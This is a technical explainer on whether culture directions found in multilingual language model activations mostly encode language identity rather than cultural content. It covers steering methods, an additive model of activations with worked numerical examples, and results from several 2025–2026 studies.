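# Separating language identity from cultural content in the activations of multilingual language models

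## What are language identity and cultural content, and why are they confused inside a model?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that reads and writes many languages with one set of parameters. Its developers train it to predict how a text continues, using very large collections of text, mostly from the web. People ask it questions in English, Turkish, Bengali and dozens of other languages, and a good answer can depend on where the person asking lives. Researchers have therefore looked for representations of particular cultures in the internal numerical state of these models, and have tried to change the cultural perspective of an answer by editing that state. They often look for these representations by comparing texts in different languages, so what they find may represent the language rather than the culture.

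### Activations, directions and steering

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers (thousands of them in most current models). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer j and token position i as

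hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾ + g⁽ʲ⁾(h₁⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ʲ⁻¹⁾)

Here g is what one layer computes, using an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network. The layer adds this result to the incoming vector rather than replacing it, so each token position has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The value of the residual stream at a given layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, outputs one token, and repeats the process.

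Single numbers in an activation seldom mean anything by themselves. Interpretability researchers work instead with directions: a direction is a vector in the same space that they take to stand for one property, such as a mood, a topic or a language. The commonest way to get one is the difference in means. One runs the model on a set of texts that have the property and averages the activations at some layer, does the same for a contrasting set, and subtracts the second average from the first. Steering then means adding the result back while the model generates text:

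h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α a number that sets how hard, and which way, to push.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes making a model write more about love by subtracting its activation for "hate" from its activation for "love" and adding the difference during generation. With invented activations of two numbers each, "love" might be (3, 1) and "hate" (−1, 1), which gives the direction (4, 0). Adding this direction at α = 0.5 to an activation of (0, 2) gives (2, 2), which is closer to "love" on the first number and unchanged on the second. The direction's second number is 0 because the two words share the same value there. If they had differed there too, that difference would also have become part of the direction, and the calculation would have given no sign that it was unintended.

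### Language identity

Language identity is the information in an activation about which language the model is reading or writing. Schut and colleagues studied it using facts about capital cities. They supposed that the activation for "the capital of Canada" is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for English, and that the activation for the same phrase in Dutch is the sum of the same Ottawa part and a part for Dutch. If so, changing the proportions in a blend of the two activations should change the language but not the Ottawa part. When they fed such blends back into the models, accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages, though the models tended to answer in English. This is decent evidence that a fact and its language are at least partly separable.

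A language direction separates one language from others on texts with the same meaning. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) compute one for English from English questions and their translations. They subtract the activation of each translation from that of its English original, then average the differences. Because both questions in a pair have the same meaning, the subtraction should remove the meaning and leave the difference in language.

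The capital of Canada, however, is Ottawa in every language, so the capital-city experiment doesn't show what happens when the answer should depend on who is asking.

### Three kinds of cultural content

Cultural content is the knowledge, default assumptions and values tied to a group of people, whatever language expresses them. Knowledge is the easiest of these to pin down, because it can be looked up and an answer is right or wrong for a given country. Han and colleagues contrast "What % of the body is water?", which has one answer everywhere, with "What is the emergency number?", for which the answer is 911 in the United States and 112 in Turkey. They call the first universal knowledge and the second culturally-adaptive knowledge.

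A default is what a model fills in when a question leaves something open. The question "What colour is a pumpkin?" doesn't specify the kind of pumpkin, so the model has to fill one in to answer. Real pumpkins can be orange or green, so what matters here is which kind the model fills in.

Values concern what people think is good, proper or important. Researchers usually measure them with surveys like the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions about topics such as religion and family. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (Jain and Chopra, 2026) lists several studies that compare models' answers in different languages with human answers to such surveys. No answer to these questions is correct for a whole country. Turks disagree about religion, for example, so a "Turkish" answer can only be one that is more common in Turkey than elsewhere.

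These kinds overlap. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million pieces of training and evaluation data according to a related division (knowledge, preferences, social dynamics, bias), and had people check a sample. The annotators agreed only weakly on the cultural label, between 0.24 and 0.57 depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly agreed far better on which place a text was about. The paper also found that factual knowledge and passing mentions of food, holidays and the like make up most of the cultural material in every dataset. A model therefore has much more opportunity to learn what people in a country eat than what they approve of.

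### Why the two travel together

Text in a language comes mostly from the places where people speak it. Dunn (2020), in *Mapping Languages*, sorted 423 billion words of web text by language and country, expecting a language like Swahili to appear only in certain regions but English and French to appear in all of them. In a model's training data, Swahili text and text from East Africa are therefore nearly the same thing. Training rewards predicting the next token correctly, and a city mentioned in Turkish text is more likely to be Istanbul than Chicago, so a model that associates Turkish with Turkey will predict better. Training does not require the model to represent the language and the country separately.

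The link between language and culture shows in what models write. Jain and Chopra wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, none containing cultural information, and gave them to five models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. They translated all the answers into English and had another language model sort them into six cultures. It assigned most answers to the culture associated with the language of the question. Jain and Chopra conclude that the content must have revealed the origin of the answers, since translation had removed the original language. This conclusion is open to doubt because a translated answer can keep turns of phrase from the original, and the six cultures matched the six languages one to one, so a trace of Hindi would have counted as Indian culture.

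A more controlled comparison supports the same conclusion for facts. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) covers 13 locales and roughly 80 models, using culture-specific and culture-neutral questions in both English and the local language. The neutral questions show how much worse a model performs just because it is working in the local language. After adjusting for that difference, the study found that models had better access to local knowledge in the local language in nearly all settings, including many where their raw scores were lower in that language.

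English is tied to the United States in particular. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked 100,000 random web addresses from each of five corpora and found that most pages were on American servers and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. A server's location is only a rough guide to the author's, but *AboutMe* (2024), which uses the places mentioned in websites' self-descriptions, also ranks the United States first, followed by the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and found that the American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 later training sets they examined.

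### Why they are not the same

Spanish is the clearest example of a language that doesn't identify a single culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) points out that a medical question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who share neither a health system nor the same beliefs about illness. In *Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties*, de la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in an open translation model that had a single label for Spanish. The model would write that someone had left a *teléfono celular* in the *coche*, combining the Latin American term for a mobile phone with the Peninsular word for a car.

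To separate the varieties of Spanish, they had to sort 250.9 million documents by origin, but web corpora rarely record where a text comes from. They trained a classifier on country domains such as .es and applied strict selection rules, which left about 71 million documents from Spain and 62 million from Latin America. The classifier was reliable on whole documents and websites but close to random on single sentences. A prompt is often a single sentence, which is enough for a model to identify the language as Spanish but usually gives little evidence of the user's country.

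A single country can also have many languages. Nigerians speak several hundred, including Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, and English is well established in the country's schools, courts and newspapers. A direction for "Nigerian culture" built from Yoruba text would leave out most Nigerians, and one built from English text would have to be distinguished from the American English that dominates the training data. Migration further weakens the link between language and culture. Dunn's corpus, for example, contains 18 million words of Turkish from German websites.

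Researchers know this but still use language as a stand-in for culture because it is always present, while a user's country, institutions and beliefs are present only if someone supplies them. Veselovsky and colleagues call language a "noisy proxy" for culture and list their assumption of a direct mapping between the two as a limitation of their study.

### The pumpkin and two ways of asking

The same group opens with an example that separates the two. Japanese pumpkins are mostly green. Native Japanese speakers often say that a pumpkin is green even when they answer in English, and they correctly say orange when asked about pumpkins in America. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, did the reverse. When asked in Japanese to give the colour of a pumpkin in one word, it answered orange, but it answered green when the question specified a pumpkin in Japan.

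Both prompts and both answers were in Japanese, so language identity stayed constant while the default changed. The model evidently had the Japanese fact available, but a Japanese prompt alone was not enough to elicit it. One pair of prompts to one model is only an illustration, but *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) describes a general tendency of models to favour Western contexts when they operate in other languages, and attributes it to the make-up of the training data.

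Research on model internals suggests how an American default could get into a Japanese answer. Schut and colleagues decoded activations at intermediate layers into words and found that models often reach the English word for a noun or verb before producing the word in the target language. For Mandarin output, this held for 41 per cent of words in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71 per cent in the more English-centred Gemma-2-27B. If a model settles on content in a form close to English, and its English is mostly American, we would expect it to describe a pumpkin as orange even in Japanese. This is an inference from two separate findings, and nobody has traced the pumpkin answer through a model to check it.

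Explicit prompting names the country, for instance by putting "I live in Turkey" before the question. Implicit prompting leaves the language of the prompt as the only cue. An explicit prompt may be in English or in the local language, so the language and the mention of a country can vary independently. Veselovsky and colleagues treat the explicit case as a measure of what a model is capable of and the implicit case as closer to what users get. They measured a gap between the two across seven models.

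### What a steered answer leaves open

Steering could close that gap without any mention of the country. But if someone computes a culture direction, adds it to the residual stream, and the answer changes, the direction may have changed the answer's perspective or only its language.

Two experiments show how hard it is to separate language identity from cultural content by looking at results. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's answers to questions about everyday life in particular regions, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. They averaged the activations of 1,000 sentences in a language, subtracted the average for the other languages, and added the resulting vector while the model answered. The sentences came from FLORES, which contains the same texts in many languages, so the vectors were language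 directions in the strict sense. The best gains were about 1.5 percentage points on individual regions, and other settings made the answers worse. The team says the method conflates language identity with culture, since it used a single Spanish code for several Spanish-speaking regions, and a vector built that way can't be used to distinguish Ecuador from Mexico.

Han and colleagues instead added their English direction to a model that was answering questions in six other languages. They had removed phrases like "in Greece" from the questions, so the language was the only hint of the country. Accuracy rose by 0.3 points on average on universal questions and fell on culture-specific ones. These scores are consistent with two explanations. The English direction may carry American content, or it may be purely linguistic and only obscure the one cue from which the model could infer where the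 user lived.

The distinction has practical consequences for users. Suppose someone who wants a Turkish perspective asks in English what alcoholic drink people around here usually have. The useful answer is rakı, with an explanation in English. If the "Turkish" direction is mostly language identity, a strong push may turn the reply into Turkish, which this person may not be able to read, and a weak push may leave whiskey as the answer. Now suppose someone asks the same question in Turkish and does not want an American answer. The reply is already in Turkish, so more Turkish language identity adds little, and the model can still recommend whiskey. A test that checked only the output language would count the first user's Turkish reply as a successful shift towards Turkey and would not detect that the second user got an American answer.

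## What does a contrast between two cultures measure?

A "Turkish" direction may change whiskey to rakı or English to Turkish, depending on the texts used to compute it. Researchers have computed culture directions from several quite different kinds of text pairs. We can use a simple model of an activation's components to work out what direction each kind should give before running any experiments.

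### An additive model of an activation

Take a text in language l that concerns or invokes culture c and has topic t. The additive model treats its activation at a given layer as a sum of vectors:

h = m + L(l) + C(c) + T(t) + I(l, c) + e

The term m is common to all texts. L(l) is what the language adds, C(c) what the culture adds and T(t) what the topic adds. The interaction I(l, c) is what a particular combination, such as Turkish text about Turkey, adds beyond what Turkish and Turkey add separately. The remainder e is specific to each text and should shrink towards zero when averaged over many texts. By convention, L, C, T and I each average to zero over the languages, cultures and topics in the data, which determines how much belongs to each term.

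Statisticians call this kind of decomposition analysis of variance. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies it to the activation at the last token of a prompt with three variable inputs, which gives a mean, three single terms and four interactions. Work on language steering usually uses a shorter version. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025), Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues wanted to stop models from answering in the wrong language. Like Al Ghussin and colleagues, they averaged a model's activations on parallel texts for each language, then subtracted the mean over all the languages, which they treat as the "content". They assume that activations on parallel texts differ primarily because of the language. In the notation above, their content vector is m plus the terms for the texts' topic and culture, and their language direction is L plus any interaction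 with that culture.

### Four ways to build a pair

The most obvious way to get a direction for Turkish culture is to take Turkish text about Turkey and subtract English text about the United States. The shared part cancels, which leaves

[L(Turkish) − L(English)] + [C(Turkey) − C(US)] + a topic difference + an interaction difference

This local-text contrast is a cross-language contrast, so it includes the full language difference. How much that matters depends on how large the language difference is relative to the culture difference. Suppose, with invented numbers in two dimensions, that the language difference is (3, 0), the culture difference is (0.6, 0.8), and topic and interaction contribute nothing. The contrast is then (3.6, 0.8), which has a length of about 3.69. Its cosine with the language axis is 3.6 / 3.69, or about 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction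 and 0 means that they are at right angles. The contrast includes the whole culture difference but points only about 13 degrees away from the language axis.

Comparing this direction with a trusted culture direction might not expose the problem. Its cosine with the true culture difference is 0.76, which seems high, but the pure language difference already has a cosine of 0.6 with the true culture difference, because the culture difference in this example points partly along the language axis. Reducing the steering strength doesn't help either. At strength α, the direction moves an activation by 3.6α along the language axis and by 0.8α on the other coordinate, so lowering α reduces both in the same proportion.

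We also can't recover the split between language and culture from the result alone. The vector (3.6, 0.8) could be a language difference of (3, 0) plus a culture difference of (0.6, 0.8), but it could equally be (3.6, 0) plus (0, 0.8), or no language difference plus a culture difference of (3.6, 0.8). Choosing between these requires a second contrast in which only the language or only the culture changes.

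A translation contrast subtracts the activations for an English text from those for its translation, which leaves the language difference plus any interaction. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) computes language vectors this way from parallel questions and answers, to help models learn a task from examples in the prompt. But the culture cancels only if the text specifies which culture is meant. "What is the emergency number?" doesn't specify a country, so the activations may reflect Turkey for the Turkish version and the United States for the English one. Some of the culture difference then enters a vector meant to capture only language.

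The choice of questions therefore matters as much as the subtraction. Han and colleagues built their English direction from 100 items of a benchmark that they use for universal knowledge, which leaves little room for a change of culture. Veselovsky and colleagues did nearly the opposite in one of their experiments. They took translated prompts that the model answered with the local option and subtracted the English versions, which it answered with the non-local one. Each pair differs in language and in the culture of the answer, so although this is formally a translation minus its original, what it measures is much closer to the local-text contrast. (It also steered less well than the vectors they made by stating a country.)

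A stated-country contrast compares the same question with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Both versions are in one language, so L cancels and the result is

[C(Turkey) − C(default)] + an interaction difference + the effect of the extra sentence

C(default) is the culture the model defaults to in the version without the sentence, which names no country. It may be close to American in an English prompt and a mixture in a Turkish prompt. The stated-country contrast for Turkey could therefore differ between the two languages just because the defaults differ. Han and colleagues delete the country from questions that name it, so their contrast also includes an unknown default.

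In Veselovsky and colleagues' version, both prompts in a pair list the same possible answers, for instance the names Sergey and Bill, so the names themselves cancel when one set of activations is subtracted from the other. But they use only pairs where the model chose the local answer with the hint and the non-local answer without it, and they take the activations from the last token, immediately before the model answers. The difference can therefore include a tendency to output one option as well as any representation of where the user lives.

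The remaining approach keeps the prompt fixed and changes the answer. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, tried to make a model answer English questions as it would answer German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. The questions were factual but had more than one defensible answer, such as the nationality of a person with two passports. Manev sampled the model's answers in each language, paired an answer it preferred in English with one it preferred in the target language, and put both into an English multiple-choice prompt in random order. The language and the question are the same for both answers, so they cancel, leaving the difference between the answers. Language still matters indirectly, because an answer counts as German if the model tends to give it in German. If the model's German answers reflect American defaults, the resulting direction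 will reproduce them.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, use the same construction for values. One of their dilemmas is about a company that considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones. They run each dilemma through the model once with each of two opposed options, always in English and without naming a country, and average the differences over many dilemmas. The C term also drops out, because neither option belongs to a country. The result is a direction from one value position to another, such as from traditional to secular, which contains no information about particular countries such as Denmark or Vietnam. Dang and colleagues add that information by choosing the steering strength that brings the model closest to a country's position in the World Values Survey.

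### Two languages crossed with two cultures

The contrasts so far each use two sets of texts. Four sets, for every combination of two languages and two cultures, allow a researcher to estimate language, culture and interaction separately. With the invented numbers from above, and English text about the United States as the zero point, the four average activations are:

| | About the United States | About Turkey |
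|---|---|---|
| In English | EA = (0, 0) | ET = (0.6, 0.8) |
| In Turkish | TA = (3, 0) | TT = (3.6, 0.8) |

The first letter stands for the language and the second for the country, with A for America. Three subtractions then give

language effect = ½[(TA − EA) + (TT − ET)] = (3, 0)

culture effect = ½[(ET − EA) + (TT − TA)] = (0.6, 0.8)

interaction = (TT − TA) − (ET − EA) = (0, 0)

The language effect averages two comparisons in which the country stays the same, and the culture effect averages two in which the language stays the same. The interaction compares the culture difference in Turkish with the culture difference in English. If we assume the interaction is zero, three of the four sets are enough to estimate both effects, and the fourth can be used to check the assumption.

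The local-text contrast, TT − EA, exactly equals the language effect plus the culture effect, whatever the interaction, because the interaction difference in the earlier formula is zero when there are only two languages and two cultures. So a researcher cannot detect an interaction from this contrast, however much Turkish text about Turkey and English text about America they collect.

If the interaction is small, a culture direction computed from English text should work in Turkish too. If it is large, the culture has no single direction shared by all languages, and one would need a separate direction for each language or group of languages. Suppose TT were (3.6, −0.8) instead. The culture difference would be (0.6, 0.8) in English and (0.6, −0.8) in Turkish. The culture effect, which is their average, would be (0.6, 0). This lies entirely on the language axis and describes neither difference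 well. The interaction would be (0, −1.6), which is longer than either culture difference. A researcher who computed the direction in English and used it on Turkish prompts would push the second coordinate the wrong way.

Culture cannot be measured outside language in a language model. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even the non-linguistic elements of a culture have to be put into words before a model can process them. A dance or a soup enters the model as a description in Turkish, English or some other language, so every contrast between two cultures compares text in the same language or in different languages.

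Said and Shock (2026), in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*, come close to a full crossed design, with twelve languages instead of two. They applied 37 sentence templates to 44 cities, languages, foods and landmarks, half of them African and half Western, and had a language model translate the 1,628 English sentences. In each language, they subtracted the average activation for the Western sentences from the average for the African ones, then measured the angle between the resulting direction and the English one. Without noise or an interaction between language and culture, the angle would be zero for every language. At layer 19 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B, the model they studied, it was 26 degrees for Danish, 42 for Finnish, 75 for Swahili and 84 for Zulu.

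This interaction appears large, but it follows a pattern. The directions in the nine African languages resembled one another much more closely (average cosine 0.746) than they resembled those in Danish, Finnish and Quechua (0.345). Several African languages may share something like an "Africa versus West" direction, and English and Danish may share a different one. However, translation quality could produce part of the same pattern. Nobody independent checked the translations, and a clumsy Zulu sentence about a Western landmark might differ from a Zulu sentence about an African one for reasons largely unrelated to culture. Said and Shock say that translation, tokenization and sentence content may all affect the measurements.

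Other researchers filling all four cells will face the same difficulty. The web has plenty of Turkish text about Turkey but less about everyday American life, so researchers usually fill the gap with translations. Some cells then contain translated sentences and others contain original ones, and researchers can mistake a difference between translated and original prose for an interaction between language and culture.

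### What a same-language contrast still contains

Keeping the language constant removes the largest known confound, but the texts can still differ in more than culture. In a second experiment, Said and Shock use 800 pairs of English sentences, each matching a sentence about the culture of Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya or South Africa with a Western counterpart. Texts like these also differ in personal names and place words, which are probably the most serious remaining confound. A direction that only made "Lagos" and "Nigeria" more likely would also make the output look Nigerian to a judge. Said and Shock show that random directions of the same length don't have the same effect as theirs, but a direction made of place names would pass the same comparison.

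The choice of token position matters here. An average over all tokens, which Said and Shock use, includes the activations at the place names. Using only the last token of a prompt avoids this direct problem, though attention can still carry information about the names to that token.

The effect of a culture is also hard to separate from the effect of individual words associated with it. Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word, such as "baklava", "Istanbul" or "lira", in front of their questions. For Turkey, this reduced the gap between explicit and implicit prompting in Gemma 2 27B from 23 percentage points to about 9, so one word evidently had much of the same effect as "I live in Turkey". The word could activate a broad representation of Turkey, or the model could just pick the option associated with baklava. Leaving such words out of the training pairs and testing on questions that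 contain none of them would help to distinguish these explanations.

Topic is easier to control. If the Nigerian sentences are about festivals and the Western ones are about offices, the difference between their activations also reflects the difference in topic. Researchers can avoid this by writing each pair of sentences on the same subject, or by filling the same templates for both cultures, as Said and Shock do in their twelve-language experiment.

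A template that appears on only one side of a contrast can affect what the contrast measures. In the stated-country contrast, only one prompt has an extra first-person sentence, so the direction may partly represent the user having said something about themselves. Comparing "I live in Turkey" with "I live in the United States" would remove this difference and replace the unknown default with a known country. Formatting can matter even when it is the same on both sides. Said and Shock got much weaker steering from raw sentences than from the same kind of sentences wrapped in the model's chat format.

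The direction may also represent only "not American". Veselovsky and colleagues raise this possibility because their main questions have two options, one of which is always from the United States. Any vector that pushes the model away from the American option will score as Turkish, Russian or Bengali, depending on where the other option comes from. They therefore repeated the experiment with five options, one from each culture. For Turkey, the share of local answers rose from 28.5 per cent without steering to 52.6 per cent with the Turkish vector.

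This is less reassuring than it seems, because the prompts were in Turkish. The language already hinted at which non-American option to choose, so steering the model away from American answers may have been enough to produce Turkish ones. The same experiment offers some support for this explanation. A vector averaged from the other countries, excluding Turkey, reached 44.1 per cent on the Turkish questions. For France, the country's own vector and the average of the others scored nearly the same (30.8 and 29.2 per cent), and for Russia the average of the others did slightly better. Much of what these vectors encode may therefore be "answer locally" or "don't answer as an American", with the prompt's language determining the country. A better test would be to use the Turkish vector on French questions with the same five options, since a specifically Turkish vector should then produce Turkish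 answers.

Said and Shock's country directions all come from contrasts with a Western side, so they could share a "not Western" part in the same way. Subtracting the Ghana direction from the Nigeria direction would cancel that shared part.

Finally, language identity may not cancel completely even when all the text is in one language. Veselovsky and colleagues told models only which language the user was speaking, without naming a country. GPT-4o gave the local answer 88.5 per cent of the time with this hint, compared with 89.2 per cent with the country named and 77.6 per cent with neither, although two of the smaller Llama models gained much less from the hint. Naming a country might similarly evoke its language. An English prompt that mentions Turkey could make Turkish words slightly more likely, and a same-language contrast would include this change.

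### Where the additive model may fail

We can always write four averages as the sum of a mean, two effects and an interaction, but this arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the interaction is small, that the remainder averages out, or that the terms correspond to separate things inside the model.

A related decomposition in *Everyone Was Right* (2026) gives reason for caution on all three. It splits the activations of words into a part for the individual word, a part for its grammatical class and an interaction between them. The word accounted for 19 to 38 per cent of the variation, the class for 1 to 3 per cent and the interaction for 2 to 8 per cent. The remaining 56 to 72 per cent was specific to the word's context. These percentages don't carry over to languages and cultures, but they show that an interaction can be larger than one of the effects it modifies, and that the remainder e can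 be the largest part of all. Averaging removes e only if the contexts don't differ systematically between the two sets, as they would if the sets used different topics or templates.

The parts also overlapped in the language models that the paper examined, and they overlapped more in wider models. The invented culture difference (0.6, 0.8) has the same kind of overlap. Its first coordinate lies along the language axis, so projecting out that axis would remove some of the culture along with the language. Han and colleagues found that the angle between their English direction and their stated-country direction changes from layer to layer, so the overlap at one layer can't be inferred from the overlap at another.

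Another difficulty is that when a prompt doesn't specify a country, the model infers the culture partly from the language. This violates the two-by-two table's assumption that a researcher can set the two separately. C then depends on l, so changing the language changes both terms. The additive model is therefore best justified for texts that state which country they are about and least justified for implicit prompts, where people most want steering to work.

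Steering also assumes that a difference between averages remains meaningful when added to a new activation. The layers above the edited one are not linear, so doubling α need not double the effect, and an activation far outside the usual range may make the model produce nonsense. Sterz and colleagues optionally restore each activation to its original length after adding a language direction, because they suspect that a change in length can make the model break down. With this rescaling, the operation is no longer simple addition, and the language and culture parts of a mixed direction need not shrink as the two-dimensional example suggests.

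## Does a culture direction mostly encode the language?

If a direction for Turkish culture mostly encodes the Turkish language, it should have little effect on a prompt already in Turkish, and a Turkish language direction should shift the cultural content of an answer about as much. Two studies bear on these predictions. Veselovsky and colleagues computed culture directions by stating a country in the prompt and tested them across languages. Al Ghussin and colleagues added language directions to models answering questions about culture.

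### The gap that steering has to close

Veselovsky and colleagues first assembled nearly 12,000 questions whose best answer depends on the country. The questions come in four sets and cover the United States, Turkey, Russia, France and Bangladesh. In the names set, the model is given an American name and a local one of similar popularity and must choose which is more likely to be the user's. The cities set uses the same format with the largest cities of each country. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the third, "distilled" set from a few examples, with questions about food, drink, traditions and laws. The fourth set comes from CulturalBench, an existing benchmark, with country names deleted. Every question has two options, one of them American, and the models were given the options in both orders.

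The local answer counts as correct. For names and cities, this tests inference about the user more than knowledge, since a person in Turkey can be called Bill.

The explicit–implicit gap is the accuracy on English questions that begin with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", minus the accuracy on Turkish translations that name no country. In percentage points, the gaps were:

| Model | Bangladesh | France | Russia | Turkey | United States |
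|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 68 | 28 | 13 | 24 | 16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27 | 34 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 24 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 57 | 53 | 23 | 44 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 46 | 32 | 47 | 20 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 11 | 25 | 9 | 11 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 34 |

Larger models tend to have smaller gaps. The average gap over the five countries falls from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B, and from 37 to 20 from the smaller to the larger instruction-tuned Llama model. Aya has the largest single gap, 68 points in Bengali, although its developers built it to be multilingual. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, Aya gave the local answer to at most 32 per cent of the Bengali prompts, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. It either favoured American answers in Bengali or often gave no valid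 answer. Another comparison in the same study puts Aya's overall gap at about 7 points, against an average of 30 in this table, so its figures deserve some caution.

The gap is measured between prompts that differ in two ways, their language and whether they name a country. Some of the gap could therefore come from models being worse at Bengali or Turkish. This is probably not the main cause, because Veselovsky and colleagues got the most consistent local answers from translated prompts that named the country.

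In the United States column, both prompts are in English and differ only in the sentence about living in the United States, yet that sentence raised accuracy by 16 to 43 points. Refusals explain part of this for GPT-4o, which declined to answer 64 per cent of the city questions and 32 per cent of the name questions when the prompt gave no country. But Gemma 2 9B refused almost no questions and still has a gap of 35 points. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that English is too widespread to point to any one country. When asked in English for a recipe for a local dish, Gemma offered ribollita, a Tuscan soup. The default in an English prompt is therefore not simply American, which matters for every contrast that subtracts that default.

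Gemma 2 9B also shows that a model can treat the language a prompt is written in differently from a language the prompt mentions. On prompts in the local language, it gave the local answer 60.4 per cent of the time. A sentence stating which language the user was speaking raised this to 83.8 per cent, close to the 88.1 per cent it reached when the prompt stated a country. So the model can infer Turkey from a mention of Turkish, but it does so less often when the prompt is merely written in Turkish.

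### Steering with a stated country

Veselovsky and colleagues ran their steering experiments only on Gemma 2 9B. They computed stated-country directions once from English prompts and once from translated ones. They also tried the contrast between translated prompts and their English originals. The table gives the percentage of local answers on two-option questions. The last column shows results without steering for prompts that name the country.

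| Country | No steering | Stated country, English prompts | Stated country, translated prompts | Translation minus English | Average of the other countries | Country in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.8 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 69.6 | 69.2 | 89.4 |
| France | 54.7 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 88.4 |
| Russia | 53.2 | 79.3 | 75.5 | 61.4 | 69.0 | 87.7 |
| Turkey | 55.9 | 76.3 | 70.4 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 91.9 |
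| United States | 52.4 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 62.1 | 61.0 | 88.3 |

Without steering, the model chose almost evenly between the two options in every language except Bengali. Directions computed from English prompts changed this considerably in Turkish and Russian, where they did slightly better than directions computed from prompts in the language itself. In Bengali and French, the local-language directions did better by about 4 or 5 points. If a culture direction depended strongly on the language of its prompts, the local-language directions should have done better in every language.

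This is the best evidence in either study against the idea that a culture direction is mostly language. Both sides of the English contrast are in English, so Turkish language identity can only enter through the mention of Turkey. The direction then improves results on prompts that are already in Turkish, where adding more Turkish language identity would help little. In the additive model, the interaction between language and culture must be modest in these layers, at least for these languages. Said and Shock found much larger angles between English and languages such as Zulu, but they used a different model and "African against Western" as the contrast.

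A 4-point difference between columns is close to a tie, because the uncertainty on most entries is 3 or 4 points either way. The steered scores are also probably all somewhat too high, since Veselovsky and colleagues report each direction at the layer and strength that worked best for that country. The general pattern doesn't depend on that choice, though. When they tried layers 15 to 30 (of 42) with strengths between −2 and 2, adding the English directions began to raise the share of local answers at around layer 19 and kept raising it until about layer 28, for both English and non-English prompts. Subtracting the directions moved the answers towards the United States.

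Veselovsky and colleagues also computed a direction from the names questions alone and used it on the other three sets. On the cities questions, it raised the share of local answers from 46.6 to 89.6 per cent, slightly more than the direction computed from all four sets did. This suggests that such a direction does more than make a few associated words more likely, since a tendency to choose Sergey over Bill would not by itself produce a preference for Moscow over Chicago.

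However, cities and names are labels for places and people, and questions about customs are a harder test. On the distilled questions, the names direction raised local answers from 48.4 to 62.4 per cent, well outside the margins of error but still far below the 84.4 per cent achieved by naming the country. On CulturalBench, local answers rose from 74.2 to 79.8 per cent, but each figure has a margin of about 4 points, so there may be no effect. The direction evidently represents something broader than names. But it closes about four fifths of the gap for cities and only about two fifths for the distilled questions, so it is much better at indicating where the user is than at eliciting local customs.

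### Directions from translations

The directions in the "translation minus English" column raised local answers by 5 to 10 points, while the stated-country directions computed in English raised them by 6 to 26. The difference is largest for Russia, at 18 points, and negligible for France.

The additive model doesn't quite imply that the weaker directions consist mostly of language. Under that model, the contrast still contains the whole culture difference, so at the same strength it should push the answer towards Turkey just as hard. Something else must reduce its effect, possibly because a Turkish prompt without a stated country contains only a faint cultural signal, as the explicit–implicit gap suggests, which leaves less culture for the subtraction to recover.

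The other possible explanation is that the large language component limits how strongly a researcher can steer with the direction. The best strengths are consistent with this, since the best strength was 1 for three of the five countries with the translation directions, but 2 for four of the five with the English stated-country directions. If the language component takes the activation out of its normal range, a researcher has to stop at strength 1 instead of 2 and adds only half as much of the cultural component. This is an inference from a coarse grid of strengths, and the published comparison doesn't include the vector lengths, which would help to check it.

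The next column shows the effect of averaging the stated-country directions of all the countries except the one in question, and it makes the translation directions look even weaker. For Turkey, this average contains nothing from Turkish prompts, yet it produced 68.0 per cent local answers, against 65.4 per cent for the direction computed from Turkish and English versions of the questions. The two are practically equal for Bangladesh and France, and the average is well ahead for Russia. So even if a translation direction contains some information about the particular country, it does not outperform a direction that contains none.

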